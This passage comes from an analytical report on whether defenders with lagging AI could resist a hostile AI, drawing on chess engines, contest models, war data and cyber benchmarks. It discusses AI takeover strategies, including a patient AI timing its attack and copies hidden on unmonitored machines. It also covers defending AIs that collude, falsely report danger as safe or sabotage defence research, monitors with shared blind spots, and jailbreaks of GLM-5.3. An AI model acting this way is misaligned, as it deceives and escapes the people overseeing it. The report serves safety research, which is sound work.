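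Here k is a decisiveness parameter, unrelated to the lead of k above. The Elo formula is this difference form if C1 and C2 are ratings and k is ln(10)/400, or about 0.0058. It is a ratio form if the inputs are strengths instead, and Jia and colleagues point out that taking logarithms converts one family into the other.

The two forms make different predictions, however, about resources that people can count, such as money or computers. Suppose the attacker has 200 units and the defenders have 100, with m = 1 in the ratio form and k = 0.01 in the difference form. The attacker wins 67% of the time under the ratio form and 73% under the difference form. If both sides' resources grow tenfold, the attacker's chance stays at 67% under the ratio form but rises above 99.9% under the difference form. If each side instead gains 1,000 units, the attacker's chance drops to 52% under the ratio form and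 stays at 73% under the difference form.

Hirshleifer thought the ratio form suited battles on open ground, where both sides are well informed and weapons stay effective. He thought the difference form suited conflicts with places to hide, poor information and a victor who gets tired or distracted. Under the difference form, a side that commits nothing can still keep something. Under the ratio form, it loses everything to an opponent who commits any amount, so neither surrender nor mutual peace can be a stable outcome.

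Hirshleifer gives an example of surrender in which one side values the prize at 400 and the other at 100. With k = 0.04, the first side commits about 66 units and the second commits none, but the second still gets 6.7% of the prize. For defenders, that share might represent offline systems and supplies that would take an attacker too much effort to track down.

Very little data exists on which form fits real conflicts. In *Technologies of Conflict*, Jia and Skaperdas (2011) found only a few attempts to estimate these functions from wars. According to one, the ratio form fits seventeenth-century European wars. The main dataset gives only the ratio of the two sides' strength for Second World War battles, so nobody can use those battles to test the difference form.

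An analysis by Rotte and Schmidt compared several causes of success in battles since 1600. Better leadership raised the attacker's chance of winning by about 45 percentage points, while increasing the ratio of attackers to defenders by one raised it by only about 5. The historians who rated the leaders knew who had won, which may have inflated the estimated effect of leadership. Still, the result suggests that how much an advantage matters depends heavily on which resource it is in, so a lead in AI ability may not have the same effect as a lead in numbers.

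Contest functions can also include draws. One version that Jia and colleagues describe adds "Nature" as a third contestant with a fixed strength, and a draw occurs when Nature wins. In Season 11, Stockfish, Houdini and Nature would have strengths of 20, 2 and 78. Without Nature, Houdini has 2 of the remaining 22 points of strength, which gives its 9% chance of winning a fight to the finish.

### Shares or the whole prize

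Hirshleifer allowed a contest success function to be read as either a side's chance of winning the whole prize or the share of the prize it gets. Defenders who score 41% would have a 41% chance of keeping everything under the first reading and would be certain to keep 41% under the second.

*Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) recommends using Tullock's formula to calculate shares in market competition and cybersecurity investment, where partial success is possible. A company that spends somewhat less on security than its attackers spend on breaking in may lose some of its data and protect the rest. Human survival and control over the most powerful AI are hard to divide, so a weaker side can't count on keeping a 41% share.

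A conflict that divides resources into shares can also end in one side's total defeat if each side fights the next round with what it kept from the last. The table uses the ratio form and starts with the defenders holding 41% of all resources.

| Decisiveness (m) | Start | After one round | After two rounds | After three rounds | After four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% | 45% | 48% | 49% | 49% |
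| 1 | 41% | 41% | 41% | 41% | 41% |
| 2 | 41% | 33% | 19% | 5% | 0.3% |

When decisiveness is low, the two sides converge, but when it is high, a small lead becomes total control within a few rounds. *The Macrotechnology of Conflict* (Hirshleifer, 2000) similarly concludes that, because each success makes further success more likely, one side is likely to dominate in the long run unless decisiveness is fairly low.

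The two sides might also agree on shares instead of fighting. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies a standard bargaining model to this possibility. In the online version of the paper, war gives each side a chance of taking everything, minus its losses from fighting, while a bargain guarantees each side a portion.

For example, suppose the prize is worth 100, each side would lose 10 by fighting, and the defenders have a 41% chance of winning. War is worth 31 to the defenders and 49 to the attacker, so both prefer any deal that gives the defenders between 31 and 51. But if the attacker believes it has an 80% chance of winning, it will demand at least 70, which leaves at most 30 for the defenders. They still want at least 31, so no deal can satisfy both sides.

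Goldstein thinks such disagreements are especially likely between people and AI, partly because AI abilities are hard to measure. Engine developers can play 20,000 games to find out which program is stronger and by how much. Neither side in a real conflict could run such a test beforehand. Even if they agreed on the odds, each would need to trust the other to keep the bargain once the balance of power had changed.

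### What happens after a failed attack

Which of these rules applies depends largely on what happens to the attacker after a failed attack. If failure exposes the attacker and people can then shut it down, the single-attempt figures apply. If failure has no consequences for the attacker, it can keep trying.

Most real cases would fall somewhere between these extremes. Let q be the chance that a drawn attack leads to the attacker's removal, and let d be the chance of a draw. If the attacker tries again whenever it can, the defenders' chance of holding out is

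1 − a / (a + b + q × d)

| Chance that a drawn attack ends the threat (q) | Houdini holds | Reckless holds | Stockfish 8 holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9% | 36% | 4% |
| 10% | 33% | 39% | 37% |
| 25% | 52% | 44% | 58% |
| 50% | 67% | 50% | 73% |
| 100% | 80% | 59% | 84.5% |

Defenders that mostly draw benefit from even a small chance of catching a failed attacker. Raising q from zero to 10% raises Stockfish 8's result from 4% to 37%, almost as much as Reckless gets from all its wins.

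It's unclear how large q would be for an AI attack. Defenders would have to notice the attack, trace it to the right system and then act effectively. If each step had an even chance of success, q would be 12.5%, and all three engines would hold out about 40% of the time.

*Warning shots for AI existential risk* (2026) gives reasons to expect trouble at each step. Nobody has established where COVID-19 came from, and a pathogen designed with AI might look natural. Cyberattacks can be easier to trace. In 2025 Anthropic partly disrupted an operation in which its Claude Code agent had done most of the work. Anthropic could do this because it hosts the model the attackers were using, but no provider is watching when attackers run a model on their own computers.

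According to the post, it is quite plausible that no incident will persuade governments to restrain AI development in general. Removing one known attacker should be easier, since it doesn't require changing policy towards the whole industry. But it may not be enough. If several systems or people can attack, ten attempts could come from ten different attackers, and catching one would not stop the others.

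Punishment can also deter an attack. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for when a nuclear first strike is worthwhile. If we ignore the cost of preparing the strike, the prize must be worth more than (1 − a) / a times the loss from failure, where a is the strike's chance of success. If we use the engines' win rates for a, the prize would have to be worth more than four times the loss for Stockfish against Houdini and 5.5 times for AlphaZero, but only 1.4 times for Stockfish against Reckless.

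The paper itself assumes that the winner of a race to build artificial general intelligence would dominate everyone else completely, so it argues that this kind of deterrence would fail in such a race. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) likewise assumes, to keep its model simple, that an AI which confronts people always succeeds. Both assumptions might hold for a very large lead, but they poorly describe the small leads in these matches, where at least 59% of games end without a win for the stronger side.

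An attacker can also choose when to attack, which makes the average win rate misleading. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* assumes that an AI will attempt a takeover only if it sees a realistic chance of success. A patient system would wait until its chance was unusually high, so defenders would face fewer but more dangerous attacks. *Will there be warning shots?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, goes further, arguing that a superintelligence would not make a clumsy attempt that people could survive and learn from.

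But waiting can be risky for the AI too. *Can the AI afford to wait?* argues that an AI that recognises this might try to seize power sooner, before it is strong enough to be confident of winning. If it did, early attacks would be more likely to fail, and the defenders' prospects would depend on how often a failed attack led to the attacker's removal.

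## How does an attack on defenders differ from a match between engines?

Chess engines start with equal forces, and neither can refuse to play. People defending themselves against a hostile AI would probably start with most of the world's computers, money and territory, and they might be able to bargain with it. Both differences should help them, although the stronger side often fails to win wars between very unequal powers. The biggest worry for defenders is that their own AI systems could all fail in the same way, or side with the attacker.

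### Unequal resources

The political scientist Arreguín-Toft (2001), in *How the Weak Win Wars*, measured a country's material power by multiplying its population by the size of its armed forces. Arreguín-Toft halved the stronger side's figure, because great powers have other commitments, and counted a war as asymmetric if the stronger side still had at least five times as much power. By this measure, the United States had about 50 times North Vietnam's power. The threshold is lower than it sounds, since a country with a little over three times as many people and troops as its opponent would reach it.

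In Arreguín-Toft's 2005 book, also called *How the Weak Win Wars*, the stronger side won 71.5% of 200 such wars fought between 1800 and 2003, but its win rate fell steadily over that period. The table's last column comes from the 2001 article, which covers slightly fewer wars.

| Period | Wars | Stronger side won | Wars in which the two sides used opposite approaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–49 | 34 | 88.2% | 5.9% |
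| 1850–99 | 78 | 79.5% | 10.1% |
| 1900–49 | 43 | 65.1% | 16.1% |
| 1950–99 | 43 | 48.8% | 22.2% |

The weaker side's 28.5% is closer to a chance of not losing than to a win rate, because the article counts stalemates and unfinished wars as defeats for the stronger side. Even so, 71.5% is a modest win rate for a side with such a large advantage. If all these wars followed the ratio form of the contest success function, the decisiveness parameter would be at most 0.4. A tenfold lead in compute gives about the same result in Oware, the game with the lowest scaling exponent described earlier.

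These figures suggest that defenders shouldn't rely on a material advantage alone. But the weaker powers in the data usually had to outlast an invader, which is much easier than conquering one. An AI that only wanted to keep running would be in a position more like theirs, while an AI trying to take over the world would have to defeat opponents with far more resources.

Defenders might also be more determined than the great powers were. Andrew Mack, another political scientist, argued in 1975 that strong states lose small wars because their survival isn't at stake, so their publics or rival elites eventually force them to give up. People who thought an AI might kill them would have no such reason to stop. Arreguín-Toft doubts that Mack's theory explains the data, partly because it doesn't account for the fall in the stronger side's win rate over time.

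Arreguín-Toft explains the outcomes of wars between unequal sides by the strategies they use. A direct approach tries to destroy the enemy's ability to fight, usually by attacking its armed forces. An indirect approach tries to break the enemy's will, through guerrilla warfare by the weaker side or attacks on civilians by the stronger one. The stronger side should win when both use the same approach and lose when they use opposite ones. According to the French Ministry of Defence's (2013) summary of his book, the stronger side won 76.8% of the 151 wars in which both sides used the same approach, and the weaker side won 63.6% of the 22 in which they used opposite ones.

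The second figure represents only 14 victories. The weaker side won about 35 wars in which both sides used the same approach, so most of its victories came where the theory predicts defeat. The theory also explains little of the trend. The share of wars with opposite approaches rose by about 16 percentage points between the first period and the last. At these win rates, that would lower the stronger side's success rate by 6 or 7 points, but the rate fell by 39.

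Other researchers explain the decline differently. *Rage Against the Machines* (2009) attributes it to the mechanisation of armies after the First World War, which made it harder for soldiers to gather information from local people. *Retribution Must Succeed Rebellion* (MacDonald, 2013) argues that the political context of these wars changed more than their character did. If mechanisation is the cause, defenders with enormous computing power could still struggle because they don't know where the hostile system is running.

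In a comment under Richardson's (2011) *Book Review*, Arreguín-Toft describes testing the strategy theory by running sets of 100 plays in the American football video game *Madden 2000*, changing only how the two teams' tactics matched up. The match-up had a statistically significant effect, even though both teams always had the same number of players. Advisers and editors thought a football simulation would damage the book's credibility, so the book doesn't include it.

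The freedom to change strategy is still an important difference from chess, where an engine can't avoid its opponent's strengths by playing another game. North Vietnam's leaders studied their early pitched battles against American forces, concluded that they would lose nearly all such battles, and moved resources into guerrilla warfare. A hostile AI that couldn't win openly might similarly spread copies of itself across poorly monitored computers.

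Guerrillas need somewhere to hide and people who support them. In the nineteenth century, the Russian army defeated guerrillas in the Caucasus partly by cutting down the forests of Chechnya where they hid. Defenders could remove an AI's hiding places by disconnecting vulnerable machines, although this would harm everyone who relied on those machines.

An attack's chance of success also depends on the attacker's aim. Patricia Sullivan, then at the University of Georgia (UGA), studied all 122 wars and military interventions since 1945 in which one of five major powers fought a weaker opponent. According to UGA's *Study finds that weaker nations prevail in 39 percent of military conflicts*, the most important factor was whether the major power could achieve its aim by force alone or needed the other side's cooperation. In a related paper by Sullivan, summarised in the Scholars Strategy Network's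 profile *Patricia L. Sullivan*, interventions that needed only force lasted 15 months on average and succeeded 75% of the time, while those that needed cooperation lasted 36 months and succeeded less than half the time.

If an AI needed people to run power stations and build chips, refusing to work for it could be an effective defence. Refusal wouldn't help if the AI had robots to do those jobs or only wanted to kill everyone. Defenders likewise need only force to seize or switch off a rogue AI's computers, unless those computers are in a country whose government won't cooperate.

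### Attack and defence as separate skills

A chess engine uses the same skills with White and Black, so one rating describes it fairly well. Breaking into a computer system and protecting one take different skills, so an AI that is behind the frontier system overall could be ahead of it at defence, or much further behind at defence than it is overall.

Security researchers measure these skills in capture-the-flag contests, in which each flag is hidden text that proves an intruder got in. In the most common format, contestants attack fixed targets that nobody is defending. The company Alias Robotics reports in *Cybersecurity AI: The World's Top AI Agent for Security Capture-the-Flag* (2025) that its agent captured 41 of 45 flags in one such contest and 19 of 20 in another. The company concludes that the format has become too easy for AI and calls for contests in which teams attack and defend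 at the same time.

*Cybersecurity AI: Evaluating Agentic Cybersecurity in Attack/Defense CTFs* (2025) reports on contests of this kind between two teams of AI agents. Defending agents patched successfully 54.3% of the time, while attacking agents gained initial access 28.3% of the time. Chance alone would produce such a large difference only about 2% of the time. But the defenders' advantage disappeared when a successful defence also had to meet operational constraints. Such constraints matter because a patch that keeps intruders out of a hospital's computers is of little use if it also stops the hospital from using them.

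The two percentages also measure different tasks, so they don't show how often a defender beats an attacker. A defender could repair a weakness after the attacker had used it, and both would have succeeded.

In a second contest, defence was the harder role. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) gave each team one attacking and one defending agent for each of ten machines, in matches that lasted 20 minutes. Models succeeded at only 20–40% of the challenges and did even worse at defence. They also rarely broke into anything, so attackers often failed to exploit a weak defence.

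These were 2025 models, and AI agents have become much more capable since then, so the success rates are weak evidence about current systems. The results of the two studies also differ on which role is easier.

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) comes closer to testing whether defenders can manage with a weaker AI. It gave an AI attacker up to an hour of computing time in each of two simulated company networks. With no defender, the attacker captured all 6 flags in the smaller network and 20 of 30 in the larger one. The researchers then defended the networks with either Claude Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a small model designed for embedded devices. They tried a single agent at a central point and a separate agent on every machine. In each arrangement, the two models protected exactly the same share of flags, though their costs differed greatly.

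This suggests that a much smaller model can sometimes defend just as well as a larger one, which is encouraging for defenders. The two models probably performed equally because the necessary defensive steps were simple enough for the small model, leaving the larger one no room to do better. The larger model could do better against attacks that require the defender to find an unfamiliar weakness. Two networks are also a small sample.

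The effect of a lag also varies between roles and tasks. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, an MIT study (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), estimated that a guard 400 rating points behind would have a 9% to 52% chance of success, depending on the game.

Defenders have an advantage because they know their own systems and can repair them before an attack. But the attacker may need only one way in, so defending ten machines at once can be as hard as surviving ten separate attacks. Dividing the network so that one breach doesn't spread could therefore help more than using a somewhat better defending AI.

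### Does skill matter less outside games?

Barak and Edelman argue that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns in strategy, starting with an analogy to forecasting. Advanced weather models beat simple ones by a wide margin over a few days, but the advantage shrinks in longer forecasts because the weather itself becomes unpredictable. They expect plans to work the same way. A plan that takes years and depends on how thousands of people react may fail for reasons nobody could have foreseen, however intelligent the planner.

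Chess lacks this unpredictability because every move has a known effect. A program in training can also return to an earlier position and try something else, whereas nobody can restart a war or a company to compare strategies.

Barak and Edelman also use data on Swedish men who took a cognitive test for the army. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, and members of parliament about 0.7. Doctors scored about 1.2, although they earned only a third as much as the chief executives. If the ability to process information were the key to leadership, Barak and Edelman would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1% of scores.

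This is weak evidence about AI. Companies and voters choose leaders for many reasons besides intelligence, and all these groups are within a narrow range of human ability. The scores can't show what a system far outside that range could do.

If the argument is right, it could greatly improve defenders' chances. Suppose an attacker has a 400-point lead in general ability, but unpredictability reduces this to a 100-point lead in long-range strategy. The attacker's expected score in a strategic contest would fall from 91% to 64%.

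Two readers who replied to the essay were not convinced. One argued that an AI needs to find only one long-range plan that gives it a significant advantage, so Barak and Edelman would have to show that no such plan exists. That standard may be too strict, since defenders need good odds, not proof that they can't lose. But the objection is a fair one to the essay's title, which predicts that AI *won't* take over in this way.

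The other reader disputed the claim that scientists and engineers pursue only short-term goals. The mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a problem about three-dimensional shapes, long before anyone knew whether it would work. Grigori Perelman later turned the outline into a proof. If research also rewards long-term planning, an AI that excels at research may be a better strategist than the essay suggests.

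The essay is also out of date on how developers train AI. It says that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions, has had very limited success outside games and other simple settings. Developers now routinely use it to train agents for long programming and research tasks, so it is less safe than it was to assume that AI lacks long-term ability.

An attack may not need a long plan. Barak and Edelman expect AI to surpass people at hacking, which they treat as a short-term skill. A cyberattack that does its damage within hours would be too quick for unpredictability to help the defenders much. Barak and Edelman answer that defenders will have powerful short-term AI too, and could use it to write far more software that is mathematically proven to be secure. The outcome of a fast attack would still depend on how good the defenders' AI was at this work and whether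 they had used it in time.

Chess suggests that humans may not stay useful in a team with AI systems. Barak and Edelman mention in a footnote that in the 1990s and 2000s, people working with engines consistently beat engines playing alone. Organisers seem to have stopped holding major tournaments of this kind, presumably because the human no longer added anything.

### The option not to fight

Organisers decide which engines play each other, but two sides in a conflict can make a deal instead of fighting, as in Goldstein's bargaining model. The political scientist James Fearon explained in 1995 why they usually have a reason to do so.

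For a prize worth 1, let p be the attacker's chance of winning a fight, c its cost of fighting and d the defenders' cost. A fight is then worth p − c to the attacker and 1 − p − d to the defenders, so both prefer a deal if

p − c < attacker's share < p + d

The width of this range is c + d, whatever p is. Inequality changes how much each side gets, but a deal exists even if one side is much stronger. If each side would lose the equivalent of 10% of the prize by fighting, an attacker with a 90% chance of winning should settle for anything above 80% of the prize, and one with a 20% chance for anything above 10%. An attacker with a 5% chance would on average lose more than it gained by fighting, so its threat to attack wouldn't be credible.

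A deal can still fail if the two sides disagree about p, and each has a reason to mislead the other. A weak AI might exaggerate its strength to get better terms, while a strong one might hide its strength to attack by surprise. Even an honest AI could find its strength hard to prove. If it demonstrated a way into the power grid, the defenders would close it, and the AI would lose that advantage.

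Arreguín-Toft says that stronger powers are particularly likely to overestimate their chances in unequal wars. According to The Wilson Quarterly (2010), the researcher Beckley hoped that a tool for predicting the winner could prevent some "foolish" invasions. Sullivan's model, one such tool, was right in 80% of the conflicts studied, compared with 61% for always predicting success for the major power. No comparable record exists for conflicts with AI.

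The other difficulty is that an AI may be unable to guarantee its promises. Suppose it has a 30% chance of winning a fight now and will have an 80% chance next year. The prize is worth 100, and each side loses 10 by fighting, whoever wins. Fighting now is worth 60 to the defenders. Next year the AI will accept nothing less than 70, which leaves them at most 30. They would do better to attack immediately, unless the AI can guarantee that it won't use its greater strength to demand more.

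The same logic applies to an AI whose position is getting worse. If people expect to have better ways to detect it and shut it down next year, they may struggle to convince it that they won't use them. Laws, courts or technical safeguards that bind both sides could make such promises more believable, but a safeguard offers little protection if the stronger side can remove it later.

Some unequal wars have ended in a settlement. Arreguín-Toft found that amnesties, power sharing, political reforms or similar measures affected the outcome of eight wars, including the Malayan Emergency of 1948–57. These were about 4% of the asymmetric wars in his data. The share of all disputes that end in a bargain must be higher, because his data exclude those settled before any fighting began.

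A weak country that knows it will lose may give in without a fight, and a strong one that expects to fail may not invade, so the wars that do happen are more likely to be those whose outcome was in doubt. The stronger side's 71.5% win rate in wars may therefore understate how much material power helps. Engine results don't have this bias because the engines play every scheduled game.

### When the defenders' AI fails or changes sides

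Engines in a tournament may have similar weaknesses, but each one always plays to win. A defender's AI may also have the same blind spots as other AI systems, but unlike an engine, it might deliberately let the attack succeed.

Having several systems helps much less if they share a weakness. Suppose three AI monitors each miss 20% of attacks. If their mistakes are independent, only 0.8% of attacks will get past all three. But if 5% of attacks exploit a flaw that all three have, at least 5% will get through, and adding more monitors with that flaw won't bring that below 5%.

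Arreguín-Toft describes how, after the Second World War, the United States, its European allies and the Soviet Union built large mechanised forces to fight each other. Competition pushed them towards similar methods, which were poorly suited to guerrilla warfare. The United States failed against guerrillas in Vietnam, as did the Soviet Union in Afghanistan. Either army might also have failed in the other's war.

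AI developers compete in a similar way and often use similar designs and training data. Barak and Edelman mention some evidence that AI systems develop the same internal representations even if developers train them differently. They see this as a reason to study those representations, since findings about one system may apply to others. But if so, an attack that works on one system may also work on others.

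Defenders could use an older model from the attacking AI's developer. It might be close to the attacker in strength, but it could share many of the attacker's flaws, and the attacker may have unusually detailed information about it. A rival company's model could be a better choice, even if somewhat weaker, provided its developers used different methods and data.

Outright betrayal by a defending AI is harder to plan for. Some proposals for supervising powerful AI have two systems debate in front of a weaker judge, in the hope that each will expose the other's false claims. Engels and colleagues warn that advanced systems might instead work together to deceive the judge. A defending AI could similarly report that a dangerous system was safe. It would only need to prefer the attacker's success to the defenders', even if it didn't share all the attacker's goals.

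Barak and Edelman suggest using AI systems restricted to short-term goals to monitor and control other AIs. Such a system should have less reason to join a long-term plan to take power. They think it may be possible to extract useful short-term components even from a system with long-term goals, although nobody knows how much ability would be lost.

Defenders could do better with a weaker but more reliable AI. Suppose their best AI would hold off an attack 59% of the time, as Reckless did in games against Stockfish, but has a 20% chance of siding with the attacker. If the defenders always lose when it does, their chance of holding out is 47%. A weaker AI that would hold off the attack 50% of the time, but has only a 2% chance of siding with the attacker, gives them a 49% chance.

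## How far behind could the defenders' AI be and still hold?

Kokotajlo fears that defenders whose AI is six months behind would lose, while the researcher Tom Davidson thinks six months might hardly matter. In December 2026, the best model that anyone could download was about three months behind the best commercial one in general ability, and around five months behind at cyberattacks. The second-place developer has sometimes matched the leader. These figures exclude unreleased models, so the real lag could be longer.

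### What the second-strongest AI could build

Vitalik considers three ways an AI might attack people: disease, hacking and persuasion. For each, he describes defences that an AI somewhat behind the leader could help to build.

Vitalik guesses that cleaner air could cut disease transmission fourfold, that telling people within hours that they have been infected could cut it threefold, and that even a crude boost to the immune system could cut it by a further factor of 1.5. Together these measures would cut transmission by a factor of 18, which he thinks would stop every existing airborne disease from spreading, even measles. The margin would be narrow for measles, because a person with it infects about 12 to 18 others in a population with no immunity, and an outbreak shrinks only when each case causes fewer than one more. An AI could also design something more infectious than measles, although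 Vitalik expects the defences to improve too.

Vitalik says he is more optimistic than most experts about defending against hacking. An attacker with the only superintelligent bug finder would find plenty of weaknesses. But if everyone had one, developers would run it on their own code and fix the bugs before release. Some bugs would remain where people hadn't worked out exactly what they wanted the software to do, or where security didn't matter enough to pay for. He doesn't expect either problem in the code that keeps people alive.

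Giving everyone an AI adviser to help them resist persuasion would be hard within the scenario's timetable. Vitalik would start with politicians, civil servants and programmers at important companies, since they make the decisions that matter most.

The physical defences depend on three conditions. First, local authorities must run security, and at least some of them must be free of the hostile AI's control. Second, the AI must be unable to hack all their defences at once. Third, it must not dominate public information so completely that nobody wants to prepare.

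Kokotajlo agreed that a rival company with trustworthy AI could prepare quickly enough against any particular attack, including a biological one, but he doubts that such a company would exist. In his picture of 2028, the leading AI companies buy up, team up with or crush their competitors, and the main Chinese company's AI is as untrustworthy as the American one.

He also doubts that surviving the first attack would be enough. France might protect its power grid and networks from a superintelligent hacker and still face an army of robots built by the American and Chinese economies. As in the situation described earlier, a draw would only postpone the result, because the attacker keeps growing.

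### Six months compared with what?

Kokotajlo says an AI six months ahead could win by thinking of a strategy that the defenders' AI had missed, or by finding a way to sabotage their preparations. He would feel better if several US companies stayed within three months of the frontier, even during an intelligence explosion, when AI rapidly speeds up its own development.

At least one of those companies would also need AI that people could trust. Kokotajlo expects the extra work of making AI trustworthy, often called the alignment tax, to delay a company by more than three months. A company that did this work could therefore start level with the leader and still fall too far behind.

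Davidson replied that six months is short compared with the years it takes to roll out physical infrastructure or to take over the world. On this view, Vitalik's argument should make people happier about a future where only one company solves alignment, and more reluctant to merge all AI development into a single project.

A simple calculation shows when Davidson would be right. Suppose the attacker's AI becomes capable of an attack at month zero but needs A months to prepare it. The defenders' AI reaches the same level L months later, and they need D months to put their defences in place. They are ready in time if

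L + D < A

If the attacker needs three years to build its own factories and the defenders need two years to equip buildings, the defenders' AI can be up to a year behind. If both need two years, any lag is too long. A cyberattack might need only days of preparation, so the defenders would have to finish preparing before the attacker's AI was capable of launching one.

So slow construction helps defenders only when the attacker has to build more than they do. An AI that wanted to replace the human economy would have to build a great deal, but one that only wanted to release a pathogen would have to build much less, and the defenders would still have to install all those filters.

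### Would anyone build the defences in time?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing advocate of caution about AI, doubts that people build defences in advance at all. He asked where he could find the AI that talks people out of psychosis brought on by other AIs, and why nobody had built it beforehand. He added that even the COVID-19 pandemic didn't lead governments to shut down laboratory research that makes viruses more dangerous. (He hadn't read Vitalik's essay, and was answering anyone who expects defensive AI to keep ahead of destructive AI.)

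Software security has since provided a partial counterexample. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview as the first AI model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish by itself. The company withheld it from general release and gave trusted defenders access through Project Glasswing. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

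The head start lasted about five months. By September, the Chinese company Zhipu AI had released GLM-5.3, which has similar abilities and open weights, so anyone can download it and run it on their own computers. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

Finding a vulnerability is also only the first step. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a test in which GLM-5.3 worked backwards from security fixes for Firefox that hadn't yet reached users. It built working attacks on six versions for about $1,000 each. In the terms used above, D was too long, and the attacker could use the published fixes to locate the vulnerabilities.

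Late October brought a burst of serious vulnerability disclosures that people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) notes reports that emergency responders were under strain and takes this as a sign that the system was working. I think the episode partly supports Yudkowsky and partly counts against him. Defenders started early because a developer chose to let them, but five months wasn't enough time to finish.

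Glasswing is also the reverse of this report's worst case, because the defenders had the strongest model and the attackers were behind. If the strongest model were itself hostile, defenders given early access to it would be relying on the attacker to check their security.

Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, objected to Vitalik's essay that in the AI 2027 scenario, the best AIs all belong to one coalition and would also be developing the defensive technology. If a defence could stop their takeover, they might fail to invent it or produce a poor version. Demski doubts that having hundreds of AI companies would help much, because they would all train their systems with similar methods and data.

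Davidson suggested a way to catch such sabotage. A company could ask its AI for the fifty most promising defence projects and have human experts draw up their own list separately. If the experts came up with an excellent idea that the AI had left out, that would be evidence that the AI was holding back, and the company could train it not to.

Kokotajlo didn't think the evidence would be clear enough. He pointed out that OpenAI doesn't adopt every reform that outside experts would recommend to prevent a concentration of power, and that nobody treats this as proof of bad intentions. An AI could likewise fund many showy defence projects and neglect the few that would work. Lukas Finnveden, another researcher, answered that the pressure would be much stronger if everyone at the company cared about defence. Kokotajlo conceded this but had imagined that the company's leaders would trust the AI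 and only a few junior employees would be suspicious.

Even several independent AIs might not be enough to protect people if none of them is trustworthy. Finnveden expects that they could cooperate against people and share the gains. Davidson thinks one of them might instead expose the others for a reward, because people can offer contracts that courts will enforce, while AIs plotting a coup have little reason to trust each other's promises. Finnveden accepts that such offers might work, but thinks there is a less than 50% chance that people would make large enough ones.

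### Does defence need the same abilities as attack?

Everyone in this exchange assumes that defenders need powerful AI of some kind. *An AI defense-offense symmetry thesis* makes the assumption explicit, stating that a defending AI would need broadly all the capabilities of the hostile AI to protect people indefinitely.

One reason the post gives is that hackers and security professionals both have to understand how computer systems work and search for weaknesses. Another is that even a very unequal war contains many local fights between two groups of soldiers with guns, so a guerrilla army and an occupying one both need people who can shoot.

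But the thesis is about which capabilities defenders need, and it allows their level to be lower than the attacker's, so it doesn't rule out a lag. The post concludes that people can't build weak AI to defend against strong AI, which seems to me more than its argument supports.

The post also mentions that defenders may get by with weaker AI if they can rule out a whole category of weaknesses at once, which is sometimes possible even though an attacker needs only one way in. A mathematical proof that a program never reads outside its own memory blocks every attack of that type, including ones nobody has thought of. Ultraviolet lamps kill many pathogens, so defenders don't need to know which one an attacker has released. In the simulated company networks described earlier, a small model protected the network as well as a much larger one did, and measures like these may have helped it.

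Paul Christiano, whose random-number model appeared earlier, proposed a more optimistic symmetry in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources could use an equivalent one to gain a similar amount of influence. They could later use that influence however they liked.

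Mathematicians use the same idea to prove that the first player can always win at Hex. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could place a token anywhere and then follow that strategy, since an extra token never hurts.

Suppose an unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and people control the other 99%. If the people split into 99 equal groups and each copied the AI's strategy, every group should end up with as much influence as the AI, so people as a whole would keep 99%.

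Christiano lists several ways the assumption could fail. People might fail to build AI that is both on their side and as capable as the hostile AI. An AI could also threaten to kill people, who may have no equivalent threat because they are physically more fragile than it is.

A lag weakens the assumption because defenders can't copy a strategy their own AI can't think of or carry out. A large advantage in resources might partly make up for this. If each group were only a tenth as effective as the opposing AI, the same arithmetic would leave people with about 91% of the influence. The figure holds only if influence grows in proportion to resources and effectiveness, and if the opposing AI can't destroy what the groups already have.

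### How large is the lag now?

Most published measurements concern open-weight models, which matter to both attackers and defenders because either can run one without a developer's permission or monitoring.

The usual way to measure how far a model lags is to find when the leading models first matched its test results. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with a general index of ability. Epoch AI, a research organisation, lists its own similar comparisons in *Open-weight models*, and *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes the latest one for cyberattack skills. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), both government bodies, run their own tests. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares models on short tasks and on longer attacks against simulated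 networks.

| Date | Measured by | Open-weight model | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Average of the leading models | General | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Average of the leading models | General | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4–7 months |
| October 2026 | Mantell and Stewart | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6–7 months |
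| December 2026 | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best overall | General | 93 days |
| December 2026 | Raschka | Amazon Ergo, the best from the US | General | 177 days |

The lag in cyber capabilities has narrowed from the 6 to 10 months that AISI measured through most of 2025. It has stayed roughly the same since July, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro became available to download in November, and on three new simulated networks it did about as well as a commercial model from June.

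Estimates of how far a model lags can differ by half a year depending on the tests used. In DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro matched models released about two months earlier. CAISI included private tests that developers can't train for, and found that V4 Pro performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

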